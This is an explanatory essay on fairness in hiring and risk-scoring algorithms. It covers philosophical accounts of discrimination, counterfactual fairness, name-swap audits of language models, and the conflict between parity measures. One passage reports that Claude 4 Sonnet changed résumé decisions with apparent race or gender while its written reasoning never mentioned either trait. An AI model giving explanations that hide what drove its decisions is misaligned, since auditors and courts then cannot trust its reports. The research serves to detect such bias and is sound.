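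Under anticlassification and the meritocratic view, the employer should pass the 320 highest scorers. Eidelson's account mostly permits this too, though the employer ought to notice what a high score reveals about the determination of an applicant from a weak school. Hellman would probably not object to a score that measures real ability. Fiss would have more reason to object, because the model helps keep group B in a lower position. For Rawls, the injustice lies mainly in the schools.

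Roemer developed his method for public policies such as taxes and school spending, but an employer could borrow it by ranking applicants only against others from the same kind of school. If the employer passed the top 32% from each kind, it would take 192 applicants from strong schools and 128 from weak ones. If the groups are evenly spread through each ranking, 160 members of each group would pass. The employer would reach outcome parity without considering anyone's group, but 96 applicants from strong schools would lose their places to people with lower scores.

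The case against pure equal treatment is that it carries past injustice forward. Many of the applicants from weak schools never had a fair chance to qualify, and rejecting them now denies them experience that the next employer's model will look for. The best reply is that the employer did not create the weak schools and cannot repair them by hiring differently. A government could improve the schools without taking a job from anyone or giving one to a less able applicant. This reply is convincing for one hospital hiring surgeons, but less so for entry-level jobs that people can learn quickly, especially if many employers use the same model. Better schools will also come too late for the current applicants.

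Pursuing equal outcomes can burden people who did nothing wrong. If the employer reached parity by adding points to every application from group B, it would help the 200 members of group B who went to strong schools and disadvantage group A applicants, including 100 from weak schools. Ranking applicants within each school would address the injustice better, because it would help those from weak schools in either group.

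A supporter of group-based points could answer that race matters inside schools too, for instance if prejudiced teachers steer Black children into lower-level classes, and that nobody has earned the part of a score that came from attending a better school. The second point weakens an applicant's claim to a place, but doesn't explain why that applicant should bear the burden of the remedy instead of taxpayers or the employer.

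### If the lower scores come from a flawed test

Now suppose that the two groups are equally able to do the job, and that group B scores lower because the score rewards an unbroken work history, which is unrelated to performance. Most of the accounts then give reasons to object to the score. On the meritocratic view, the score is wrong because it doesn't find the best applicants. Rawls would agree, since he also wanted positions open to talent. For Eidelson, the score misjudges people. Fiss would see status-harm with no gain in performance to set against it. Roemer's method would give no reason to treat work history as effort if the gaps came from illness or layoffs.

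Anticlassification is the exception, because a score that ignores group membership and applies to everyone does not violate it, however badly the score measures ability. A supporter of anticlassification can call using the test a poor business decision but needs some other principle to call it unfair. Whether the test is wrong on Hellman's view is less clear, because an honest mistake may demean nobody, though keeping the test after discovering the mistake would be harder to excuse.

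Replacing the test for everyone would satisfy all of these views. Adding points for group B might produce similar selection rates, but it would violate anticlassification and still judge people within each group by the bad measure.

The selection rates are the same in both cases, so anyone who looks only at outcomes cannot tell the cases apart. That is a serious objection to treating equal outcomes as a goal in itself. The best response is to treat unequal outcomes as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the political theorist Anne Phillips defends equality between groups as an indicator of whether individuals have equal opportunities. On this view, an employer with unequal selection rates must find out which case it is in. Disparate impact law uses statistics in a similar way.

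Some cases fall between the two, such as the encyclopedia's example of a restaurant owner who is not prejudiced but whose racist customers will return less often if a member of a minority group serves them. The owner predicts this correctly, and bringing customers back is part of the job, so minority applicants are less "qualified" in a commercial sense. A model trained on customer ratings could learn the same pattern. An accurate score can therefore pass on an injustice that is happening now. The argument for ignoring that injustice is much weaker than in the schooling case, because an employer who hires according to customers' prejudice takes part in the discrimination.

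### What people think of these algorithms

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on the opinions of US residents. In one, 598 people read about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interviews. In the other, 595 people read about an algorithm that recommends whether courts should release defendants on bail.

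The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read one of four descriptions of an algorithm. A "fair" algorithm treated everyone equally regardless of group, an "affirmative" one favoured historically marginalised people among those with similar qualifications or records, and a "discriminatory" one favoured the historically privileged. The fourth description gave no information about groups. Before reading the description, some participants read about past and present injustice or judged how fair such decisions are in their country. Everyone then rated the algorithm's fairness, objectivity and trustworthiness, and how much they supported it.

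The fair algorithm scored better than both the affirmative and the discriminatory ones on every measure. In hiring, people preferred the affirmative algorithm to the discriminatory one, but for bail they rated the two about equally badly. The type of algorithm accounted for 19% of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24% for bail, after setting aside the other factors in the analysis.

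People disagreed mainly about the affirmative algorithm. In hiring, liberals rated it about as highly as the fair one, while conservatives considered it as unfair as the discriminatory one. For bail, political differences were not statistically significant, but non-white participants rated the affirmative algorithm more highly than white participants did. These effects accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation.

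Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree because they differ on who is marginalised. Liberals were more likely to name racial minorities and several other groups as marginalised. But people's political views could shape both these beliefs and their ratings of the algorithms. Reading about injustice also did not significantly change participants' opinions of the algorithms, which is some evidence against the explanation. However, the text they read named no particular groups, and a more specific one might have had more effect.

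The fair algorithm's popularity doesn't show that equal treatment is the right target. The hiring experiment described applicants with similar qualifications, so participants weren't asked what to do when worse schooling has left one group less qualified. The participants were also online volunteers, not a representative sample; 67% were white, and on average they were slightly liberal. Even a representative majority could be wrong; segregated schools, for example, had wide support among white Southerners. Rules against discrimination exist partly to protect minorities from majorities.

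Public opinion may still have some authority. Roemer and Trannoy leave it to each society to decide what people are responsible for, and then calculate what equal opportunity requires. This approach works poorly when a society is divided, and a company whose model has users in many countries cannot rely on any one society's answer.

Public opinion can also affect the choice of remedy. Siegel (2011), in *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, finds that worry about social division has led the Supreme Court's swing justices to uphold some race-conscious remedies and restrict others. Someone who shares that worry has a reason to replace a flawed test for everyone instead of adding points to group B's scores, even if the same number of people from each group would pass either way.

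## Measuring equal treatment by changing only the protected attribute

A swap test can apply *Bostock*'s but-for question to a screening model, but the tester has to decide what else should change with the applicant's race. Under the best-known formal definition, everything that race has influenced must change too, while most tests of language models change only a name or a few words.

### Counterfactual fairness

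Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. Their definition requires, for every possible prediction *y* and every alternative group *a′*:

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

For an applicant to the employer in the running example:

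- *A* is the protected attribute, such as race, and *a* is the applicant's actual race.
- *X* is everything else the employer can observe, such as experience and postcode, and *x* is what this applicant's résumé contains.
- *U* stands for background factors that nobody observes directly and that race does not cause, such as natural talent.
- Ŷ is the model's prediction. Ŷ(A←a′, U) is the prediction the applicant would have received if their race had been *a′* and their background factors had stayed the same.

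The condition after the bar is identical on both sides because both sides describe the same real applicant. To calculate the right-hand side, the tester estimates *U* from the applicant's actual details, changes *A*, recalculates everything in *X* that race influences, and then obtains a new prediction. This requires a causal model, which is a set of equations that specify which facts affect which others.

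In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are more likely than other people to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive. An insurer that charges more for red cars will therefore overcharge this group, even if it never records anyone's race.

Some invented numbers make the definition easier to follow. Suppose a person's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to this group. A member of the group with a taste of 3 then has an aggressiveness of 2, and would have had a taste of 2 as a member of another group. The insurer could predict this driver's risk with either of two formulas:

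| Formula | Actual prediction | Prediction if race and taste both change | Prediction if only race changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-only: taste for red | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Adjusted: taste for red, minus 1 for members of the group | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The colour-only formula does not use race but violates the definition. The adjusted formula satisfies it by using race to cancel out the group's taste for red. In a test that changed only race, the colour-only formula would pass and the adjusted formula would fail. As *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) explains, "other things being equal" in this definition covers only things that the protected attribute does not cause. A US employer could not safely copy the adjusted formula, because race would change the score of an otherwise identical application.

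The definition also comes close to requiring equal outcomes. Kusner and colleagues prove that a model satisfies it if the predictions depend only on things the protected attribute does not cause. Suppose belonging to group B led many applicants to attend weaker schools, which lowered their scores. The employer would have to remove that effect, and both groups would then pass at about the same rate if nothing else separated them. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the definition is, in general, nearly equivalent to outcome parity, also called demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues mention a variant that lets the attribute affect predictions by some routes and not others. An employer could use it to let differences in experience count, but someone would have to decide which routes are fair.

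### The swap test

Nobody has a reliable set of equations for how race shapes a résumé, so people who test language models usually skip that step. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) reduces the definition of counterfactual fairness to counterfactual consistency. An early test of this kind for text, which Demir and colleagues trace to 2019, swapped a word naming a group in a comment and compared the scores from a toxicity detector.

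A tester can signal the attribute with a name, a pronoun or an explicit statement such as "the applicant is a 30-year-old white woman". A statement is clear, but real résumés seldom contain one. A name is more realistic, but it may suggest a person's age or social class. Tonneau and colleagues found that different signals of the same trait can lead to different conclusions about a model's bias.

A test that changes only the name covers less than the formal definition, which also requires changing any proxies that race has influenced, such as postcodes and colleges.

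A study of call-centre software suggests how much a name-only test can miss. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) gave 18 models 3,000 real transcripts of customer calls and asked yes-or-no questions about the worker's performance, such as whether the worker had greeted the customer. When the researchers changed only the worker's name to suggest a different ethnicity, 6.02% of the answers flipped on average. This rose to 9.71% when they also added cultural or linguistic cues, such as a few words of Spanish. For religion, the figures were 6.25% and 9.24%. The added words might have changed more than the worker's apparent identity, although human checkers judged that 98% of these transcripts kept their meaning.

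Removing names does not solve the problem either. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models on 620 résumés and found that the prose could still reveal an applicant's ethnic background. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises other research that found models make racist decisions based on dialect alone.

A tester can also change the proxies, but other differences might then explain the result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. They compared two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with two mostly white ones, Georgetown and Emory. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, but colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus. To check whether race was responsible, they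 used a separate dataset to find patterns in the models' internal activity that tracked race. Neutralising these patterns removed most of the difference, which is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

### Two early tests by AI companies

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as whether to make a job offer, approve a mortgage or grant parole. Each question had blanks for the person's age, gender and race. Filling them with nine ages, three genders and five racial groups produced 9,450 versions (70 × 9 × 3 × 5).

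The researchers recorded the model's probability of answering "yes", which can expose a small bias that never changes the final answer. They then compared each group with a white man aged 60:

discrimination score = average log odds of "yes" for the group − average log odds of "yes" for the white man aged 60

The log odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A score of zero means no difference, and a score of +1 means a 50% chance of "yes" would rise to 73%. The scores came from a regression, but simple differences in averages gave very similar results.

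Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and it was less favourable to people over 60. The racial effects were much smaller when a name implied race instead of an explicit statement, and for Black names the effect was no longer statistically significant. Adding an instruction to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, removed most of the differences.

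The method assumes that "yes" is a good outcome for the person concerned. If it isn't, a positive score indicates harm. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) excluded five faulty scenarios out of 70, two of them because "yes" was not a good outcome. The remaining 65 are still a reasonable basis for judging the overall pattern, but results for a single scenario need more careful interpretation.

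Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI tested the company's models on real conversations instead of invented decisions. They took the first message of each conversation, generated new answers under different user names, and had another language model compare the answers. They used only the first message because a different answer might have changed what the user wrote next. The study covered six models and 66 common tasks, with names suggesting two genders and four racial groups.

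Two answers to the same message can differ by chance, so a count of stereotyped pairs would exaggerate the bias. Suppose that in 5% of pairs Mary's answer suggests nursing and John's suggests medicine, while in 4% the answers are the other way round. Chance should produce both patterns equally often, so the researchers subtracted the second rate from the first, leaving a net rate of 1% in this example.

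The results could depend on small details of wording. In the "ECE" example, asking for "some" simple projects instead of "5" removed the difference between the names. The results for race are also less certain than those for gender, because human raters agreed less often with the comparing model about racial stereotypes. A test that changes only names cannot detect unfair treatment based on how different groups write or what they ask about.

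### Résumé audits that point in opposite directions

Economists swapped names on résumés to test for discrimination long before language models existed. In a 2004 experiment, they sent fictitious applications to employers in Boston and Chicago, and applicants with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* repeated this design with 14 models and about 6,000 real job advertisements. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of candidates with the same education and work history but different names, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, chose candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, a larger gap than the 1.6 points a recent field experiment found among large US employers. None of the 13 later models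 significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

A small gap between groups can hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by only 3.01 points overall, but it reached different decisions on 3,643 pairs, or 15%. It favoured the Black name in about 2,180 of these and the white name in about 1,460. These flips mostly cancel out when an employer compares selection rates, but they still affect applicants who would have got an interview under another name. Some flips may reflect the particular names used rather than race, and swapping one white name for another would show how many.

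Results from other audits differ from this pattern and from one another. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* lists one in which hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, and another, with over 750,000 prompts, in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names. It also describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage. They specified 36 comparisons in advance, and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking a model to rank people instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

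The wording of a test might explain part of the disagreement. Karvonen and Marks started with simple hiring prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points, even with the instruction still in place. The gap for a smaller model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11.

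The effect was hard to predict. When the large models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, the gap disappeared, but it came back when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but deleting them left the gap about the same.

The models' explanations did not help reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either trait. A court or an auditor who read only these explanations would have found no evidence of bias.

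An employer should therefore test a model with the prompt it will use. The encouraging result for GPT-5.4 mini came from a prompt that named the employer and the job but did not describe the company's culture or set a strict limit on the number of candidates, so it does not rule out a gap under the conditions that Karvonen and Marks tested.

### Separating bias from random variation

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can pass a résumé on one run and reject it on the next. If a swap test runs each version only once, this random variation may look like discrimination. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* avoided the problem by switching off the randomness, but companies often leave it on.

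The call-centre study measured it instead. For each model, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues calculated the flip rate, the share of yes-or-no answers that changed between two versions of a transcript. They also ran the original transcripts several times without changing anything, to see how often the model contradicted itself:

| Model | Answers that flipped after a change | Answers that flipped with no change |
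|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.41% | 1.33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 flipped almost equally often after a change to the transcript, but the flips are stronger evidence of bias in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It never contradicted itself on an unchanged transcript, so the changes explain all of its flips, whereas most of DeepSeek-R1's could be random. Claude 4 Sonnet flipped least often after a change, but still about four times as often as it did by chance.

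These figures average over 13 kinds of change, only some of which involved protected attributes, so they don't measure racial or gender bias. Showing the models old coaching notes about the worker, for instance, flipped 16.44% of answers on average, compared with 6.78% for changing the worker's gender.

Subtracting the random flips from the total can also make a real bias look tiny. Suppose a model passes an applicant 50% of the time under one name and 60% of the time under another. If a tester runs each version once, the chance of different answers is:

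0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50

Two runs under the first name would disagree 50% of the time, and two runs under the second 48% of the time, for an average of 49%. The 10-point bias has therefore added only one point to the flip rate. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of medical AI systems, gives the general rule that if the two pass rates differ by δ (here 0.1), the flip rate rises by δ² (here 0.01) above the average random rate. A model whose flip rate is no higher than its random rate could still be biased.

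The rule holds only if the tester measures randomness under both versions. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues measured it only on the original transcripts, and with that baseline the excess can be negative even when a bias exists. A better test runs each version many times and compares the rates of yes answers, which makes a difference such as 50% versus 60% easy to see.

Free text has the same problem. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) sent 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, from users who stated their age group, gender and whether they were immigrants. Neither model refused anyone. GPT-4 used significantly more cautious phrases, such as "might" and "it depends", with younger men, while Llama's emotional tone varied more widely between groups. Statistical tests across the 30 requests give some protection against chance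 results. But the researchers generated only one answer per prompt from each model, so the study cannot show whether the same user would have seen just as large a difference by asking twice.

### Whether race can be changed on its own

Some critics think the comparison itself is confused, and better statistics would not answer their objection. In the 2019 article *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is not a separate trait that one can switch while everything else about a person stays fixed. Being Black in the United States is partly a matter of where people live, how institutions treat them and how others interpret their behaviour. A tester who holds all of that constant and changes only a label leaves most of what makes race important unchanged.

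Lily Hu, a philosopher, and Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to sex in the 2020 paper *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* Causal models usually treat sex as a prior fact that affects other things, such as career choice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that some of these things are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, so a tester cannot treat them as separate effects and hold them fixed.

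An employer may see a five-year break to raise children as ordinary on a résumé with a woman's name and unusual on one with a man's, so the same words give the employer different information. If a model scores the two résumés differently, the tester still has to decide whether it discriminated or correctly accounted for such breaks being rarer among men, because the test can't distinguish the two. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes a related point about the formal definition, which requires someone to choose which imaginary worlds to consider and what makes them close to the real one.

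Defenders of the swap test can reply that it measures only how a model responds to a signal. The tester changes some text and records what the model does, without claiming to know what Emily's life would have been like if she had been Black. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) takes this approach in a résumé test with 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. It describes the group labels as shorthand for the signals that names send.

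Changing only the name can show that the name affected the score, without settling what race is. It is harder to show that the model responded to race, because the name might also suggest social class. Testing many names helps, and so does finding the same bias with a different signal of race.

The objection is stronger against the full definition of Kusner and colleagues, which requires a tester to work out how a person's whole history would have differed with a different protected attribute.

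### When the answers should differ

Swap tests usually assume that the right answer does not depend on the protected attribute, but for some requests it does. If a 30-year-old woman has sudden pain in her lower abdomen, a doctor will normally consider a pregnancy test. Changing "woman" to "man" should change the advice, and a test that required identical answers would penalise a model for correctly making that change.

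Wang, Phan and colleagues built a benchmark for requests of this kind in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, the paper with the hijab and baseball cap example. The benchmark has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. Some questions involve a difference between groups that should affect the answer, such as a legal rule that applies to only one group, and others do not. One score measures whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should, and another measures whether it does so only when it should. A model that always treats everyone identically would do perfectly on an ordinary swap test but completely fail on the first score.

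The researchers tested ten models and found that some that scored almost perfectly on earlier fairness tests did much worse at recognising relevant differences. Common methods for reducing bias could also backfire. For example, an instruction to ignore race and gender may help a model judge résumés but also lead it to give a wrong answer about the law.

Even questions of fact can have disputed or changing answers. US laboratories long used formulas for kidney function that gave higher estimates for Black patients than for others with the same test results. In 2021, a task force of American kidney specialists recommended a formula that doesn't use race. A tester who wrote an answer key in 2020 might have marked a model wrong for ignoring race when estimating kidney function.

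For medical decisions, *Instability Floors* describes a test in which clinicians first set a range of acceptable actions for each patient. The test counts a change in the model's choice as a flip only when both choices fall within that range. If the model gives one patient an acceptable treatment and the other a dangerous one, the test treats this as a medical error, not as evidence of sensitivity to race or sex. The drawback is that it takes a separate test to detect a model that makes dangerous errors mainly with one group.

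Ordinary conversations rarely have an agreed range of acceptable answers. Demir and colleagues point out that OpenAI, in its study, judged stereotypes the same way in every task, without first considering whether a difference was warranted. Restaurant recommendations received one of the study's higher ratings for racial stereotyping. A model might, for example, suggest an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name. Some users might welcome the suggestion and others might resent it, and the model can't tell which from a name.

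## Measuring equal outcomes and the conflict with equal treatment

An auditor can run a swap test on a single applicant but can judge equal outcomes only across whole groups. Researchers have proposed several ways to compare groups. These measures conflict with one another, and some also conflict with equal treatment.

### Three measures of equal outcomes

In the formulas below, *A* is an applicant's group, *S* is the model's score, Ŷ = 1 means the applicant passes, and *Y* = 1 means the applicant could do the job well.

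Demographic parity, the technical name for exact outcome parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), compares like with like. Qualified applicants must pass equally often in both groups, and so must unqualified ones:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and y = 0

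Calibration concerns the score instead of the decision. If 60% of the group A applicants who score 70 could do the job well, the same must be true of the group B applicants who score 70:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s

The earlier search for a less discriminatory model supposed that 180 applicants in group A and 160 in group B could do the job well. With those figures, the employer's current model performs as follows:

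| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 140 of 180 (78%) | 90 of 160 (56%) |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 60 of 320 (19%) | 30 of 340 (9%) |
| Passing applicants who are qualified | 140 of 200 (70%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |

The second row gives grounds for a stronger complaint than the first because it concerns people who could have done the job. But employers can rarely calculate it, since they never learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so selection rates are much easier to audit.

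A perfect model would pass exactly the qualified applicants, 180 in one group and 160 in the other, so its selection rates would be 36% and 32%. It would violate demographic parity but satisfy equalized odds. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) describes this as the motivation for equalized odds.

Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, object that a ratio of selection rates does not measure how good the test is. They subtract the share of each group that is qualified from the share that passes. This gives +4 points for group A (40% − 36%) and −8 points for group B (24% − 32%). The groups' pass rates differ by 16 points, and qualifications account for only 4 of them. The index's weakness is that each unqualified applicant who passes cancels out a qualified one who fails. A model that passed the right number of people from each group, all of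 them unqualified, would get a perfect result.

### Why the measures exclude one another

The conflict between error rates and calibration became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups.

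Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains how they fit together. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. The tool correctly labels some of these people high-risk and misses the rest. If 65% of its high-risk labels are correct, then every 65 correct labels come with 35 false ones. Dividing the false labels by the number of people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR):

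FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

PPV is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first factor, the odds of reoffending, is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If the tool had a PPV of 65% and an FNR of 35% in both groups, its false positive rate would have to be 36% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. No adjustment to the tool can equalise PPV, FNR and the false positive rate across the groups while their base rates differ.

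Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They use a strict form of calibration, in which 30% of the people who score 0.3 in each group must turn out to be positive cases. They also require that positive cases receive the same average score in both groups, and that negative cases do too. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If the average is *x* for positive cases and *y* for negative ones, then

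p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

For example, if *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.3, *p* has to be 43%. Two groups can share the same *x* and *y* only if they have the same base rate, or if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the score predicts perfectly. Even coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The proof holds for human judges as well as for algorithms.

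These results do not make every imbalance unavoidable. In the running example, the base rates are 36% for group A and 32% for group B. If PPV and FNR were equal across the groups, this difference would make group A's false positive rate about 1.2 times group B's, but it is actually 2.1 times as high. The employer could therefore remove much of the imbalance before reaching the limit set by the theorem.

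### Three policies for the same 1,000 applicants

Neither theorem concerns what happens when only an applicant's group changes. Comparing three policies that each pass 320 people shows how equal outcomes and equal treatment interact. The figures are illustrative.

| Policy | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio of selection rates | Decisions that flip in a swap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off on the current score | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0 |
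| A higher cut-off for group A than for group B | 176 | 144 | 0.82 | 96 |
| One cut-off on a better test | 174 | 146 | 0.84 | 0 |

Group cut-offs narrow the gap by making some decisions depend on group membership. Suppose that 54 applicants from group A and 42 from group B score between the two cut-offs. The 54 fail and the 42 pass, but each would get the opposite result as a member of the other group. Compared with the single cut-off, 24 members of group A lose their places and 24 members of group B gain them. The other 48 applicants get the same result as before, but that result now depends on their group.

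The better test might score a sample of the work itself instead of rewarding an unbroken work history, as the old one did. It narrows the gap slightly more than the group cut-offs do without making anyone's result depend on their group, so for this employer the conflict between the two targets came from a bad test.

At another employer, members of group B might score lower because weak schools left them less prepared, and an accurate work sample could again pass 200 and 120. That employer would have to accept the gap, treat the groups differently, or stop simply choosing the highest scorers. How much the two targets conflict therefore depends on why the scores differ and which alternatives exist. An auditor can't learn either from the selection rates, which are almost the same under the second and third policies.

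Models with similar accuracy but smaller gaps between groups may be common. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues studied sets of almost equally accurate models on three standard datasets in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025). On German Credit, which has 1,000 records, they could eliminate the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions by giving up less than half a percentage point of accuracy. But their method switched the least certain predictions from positive to negative in the favoured group and from negative to positive in the other, which amounts to using a different cut-off for each group. It changed the predictions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men.

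They also sampled models at random and used sex only to compare the results, which is closer to looking for a better test. Choosing the fairest of 40 models could cut the German Credit gap by 46%, while lowering accuracy by up to two percentage points. On a larger set of health records, sampling from all possible models achieved little. Both methods considered models that ordinary training might never produce, so a developer may find fewer good alternatives in practice.

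### Equal rates reached through proxies

A model can pass a swap test and produce similar selection rates without being any better at judging who can do the job. Some developers use the protected attribute during training to bring selection rates closer together, but withhold it from the finished model. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows how such a model can go wrong.

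Researchers invented data on 2,000 job applicants. In these data, past hiring had depended only on experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. A model trained to equalise hiring rates between men and women hired women at about 105% of the rate for men by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old process would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men who lacked the experience. Changing "female" to "male" in an application would not reveal the problem, because sex is not one of the model's inputs.

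The same thing happened with real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost equal rates, so the researchers introduced bias by marking a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The method for equalising the rates then turned 43 predicted admissions into rejections. Five of those applicants were women whose other details resembled those of male applicants.

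*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a model could favour applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. This would penalise women who had entered a male-dominated field and discourage others from following them.

Lipton and colleagues prove that setting a separate cut-off for each group is the most accurate way to reach a given level of parity. An employer who wants to shift places from group A to group B loses the least accuracy by rejecting the weakest successful applicants from group A and accepting the strongest unsuccessful ones from group B. A model without data on group membership can only infer it, so it changes the decisions for some of the wrong people. On the admissions data, the method that hid applicants' sex raised the ratio of women's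 to men's admission rates from 71.4% to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

US employers can seldom take advantage of this, because the law bans different cut-offs for different groups on employment tests. That gives developers a reason to prefer the hidden method, which is less accurate and makes it harder to see who lost a place and why. An auditor can look for this problem by checking whether each feature that narrows the gap also predicts job performance, as a work sample should and hair length would not.

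### Accuracy as a rival to both targets

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reject both parity and blindness to protected attributes as general rules. They would usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one cut-off to everyone. A judge deciding on bail, for instance, would detain a defendant if

risk of violent crime ≥ cost of detention ÷ benefit of preventing the crime

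If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the cut-off is 25%.

Error rates will usually differ between groups under this policy, because risks are distributed differently within each group. An error rate averages over many people far from the cut-off, so it is poor evidence of whether both groups face the same standard. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. In the running example, the cut-off is the same for both groups, but 75% of the successful applicants from group B are qualified, compared with 70% from group A. This difference could be misread as evidence that group B had to meet a higher standard.

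A group's error rates can improve when the group is treated worse. Suppose courts detain 300 of 1,000 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. Police then start arresting Black people for minor drug offences, and courts release all 500 of the new defendants, none of whom reoffends. The false positive rate falls to 20% (300/1,500), although courts still detain the same 300 people and police have arrested 500 more.

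Equalising error rates can also hurt both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimate that the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates in Broward County would replace the 25% risk cut-off for detention with 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Courts would then detain some white defendants whose risk did not justify it and release more high-risk Black defendants. If most violence happens within communities, those releases would mostly harm Black residents.

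Equal treatment can overstate one group's risk. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, but COMPAS scored both sexes the same way. Fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with over 60% of the men. A court that applied one cut-off to these scores would pass a swap test but detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than men it released. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its highest court accepted this in 2016 because it made the predictions more accurate. In *Manhart*, the pension case, the employer lost even though its predictions about men and women were accurate.

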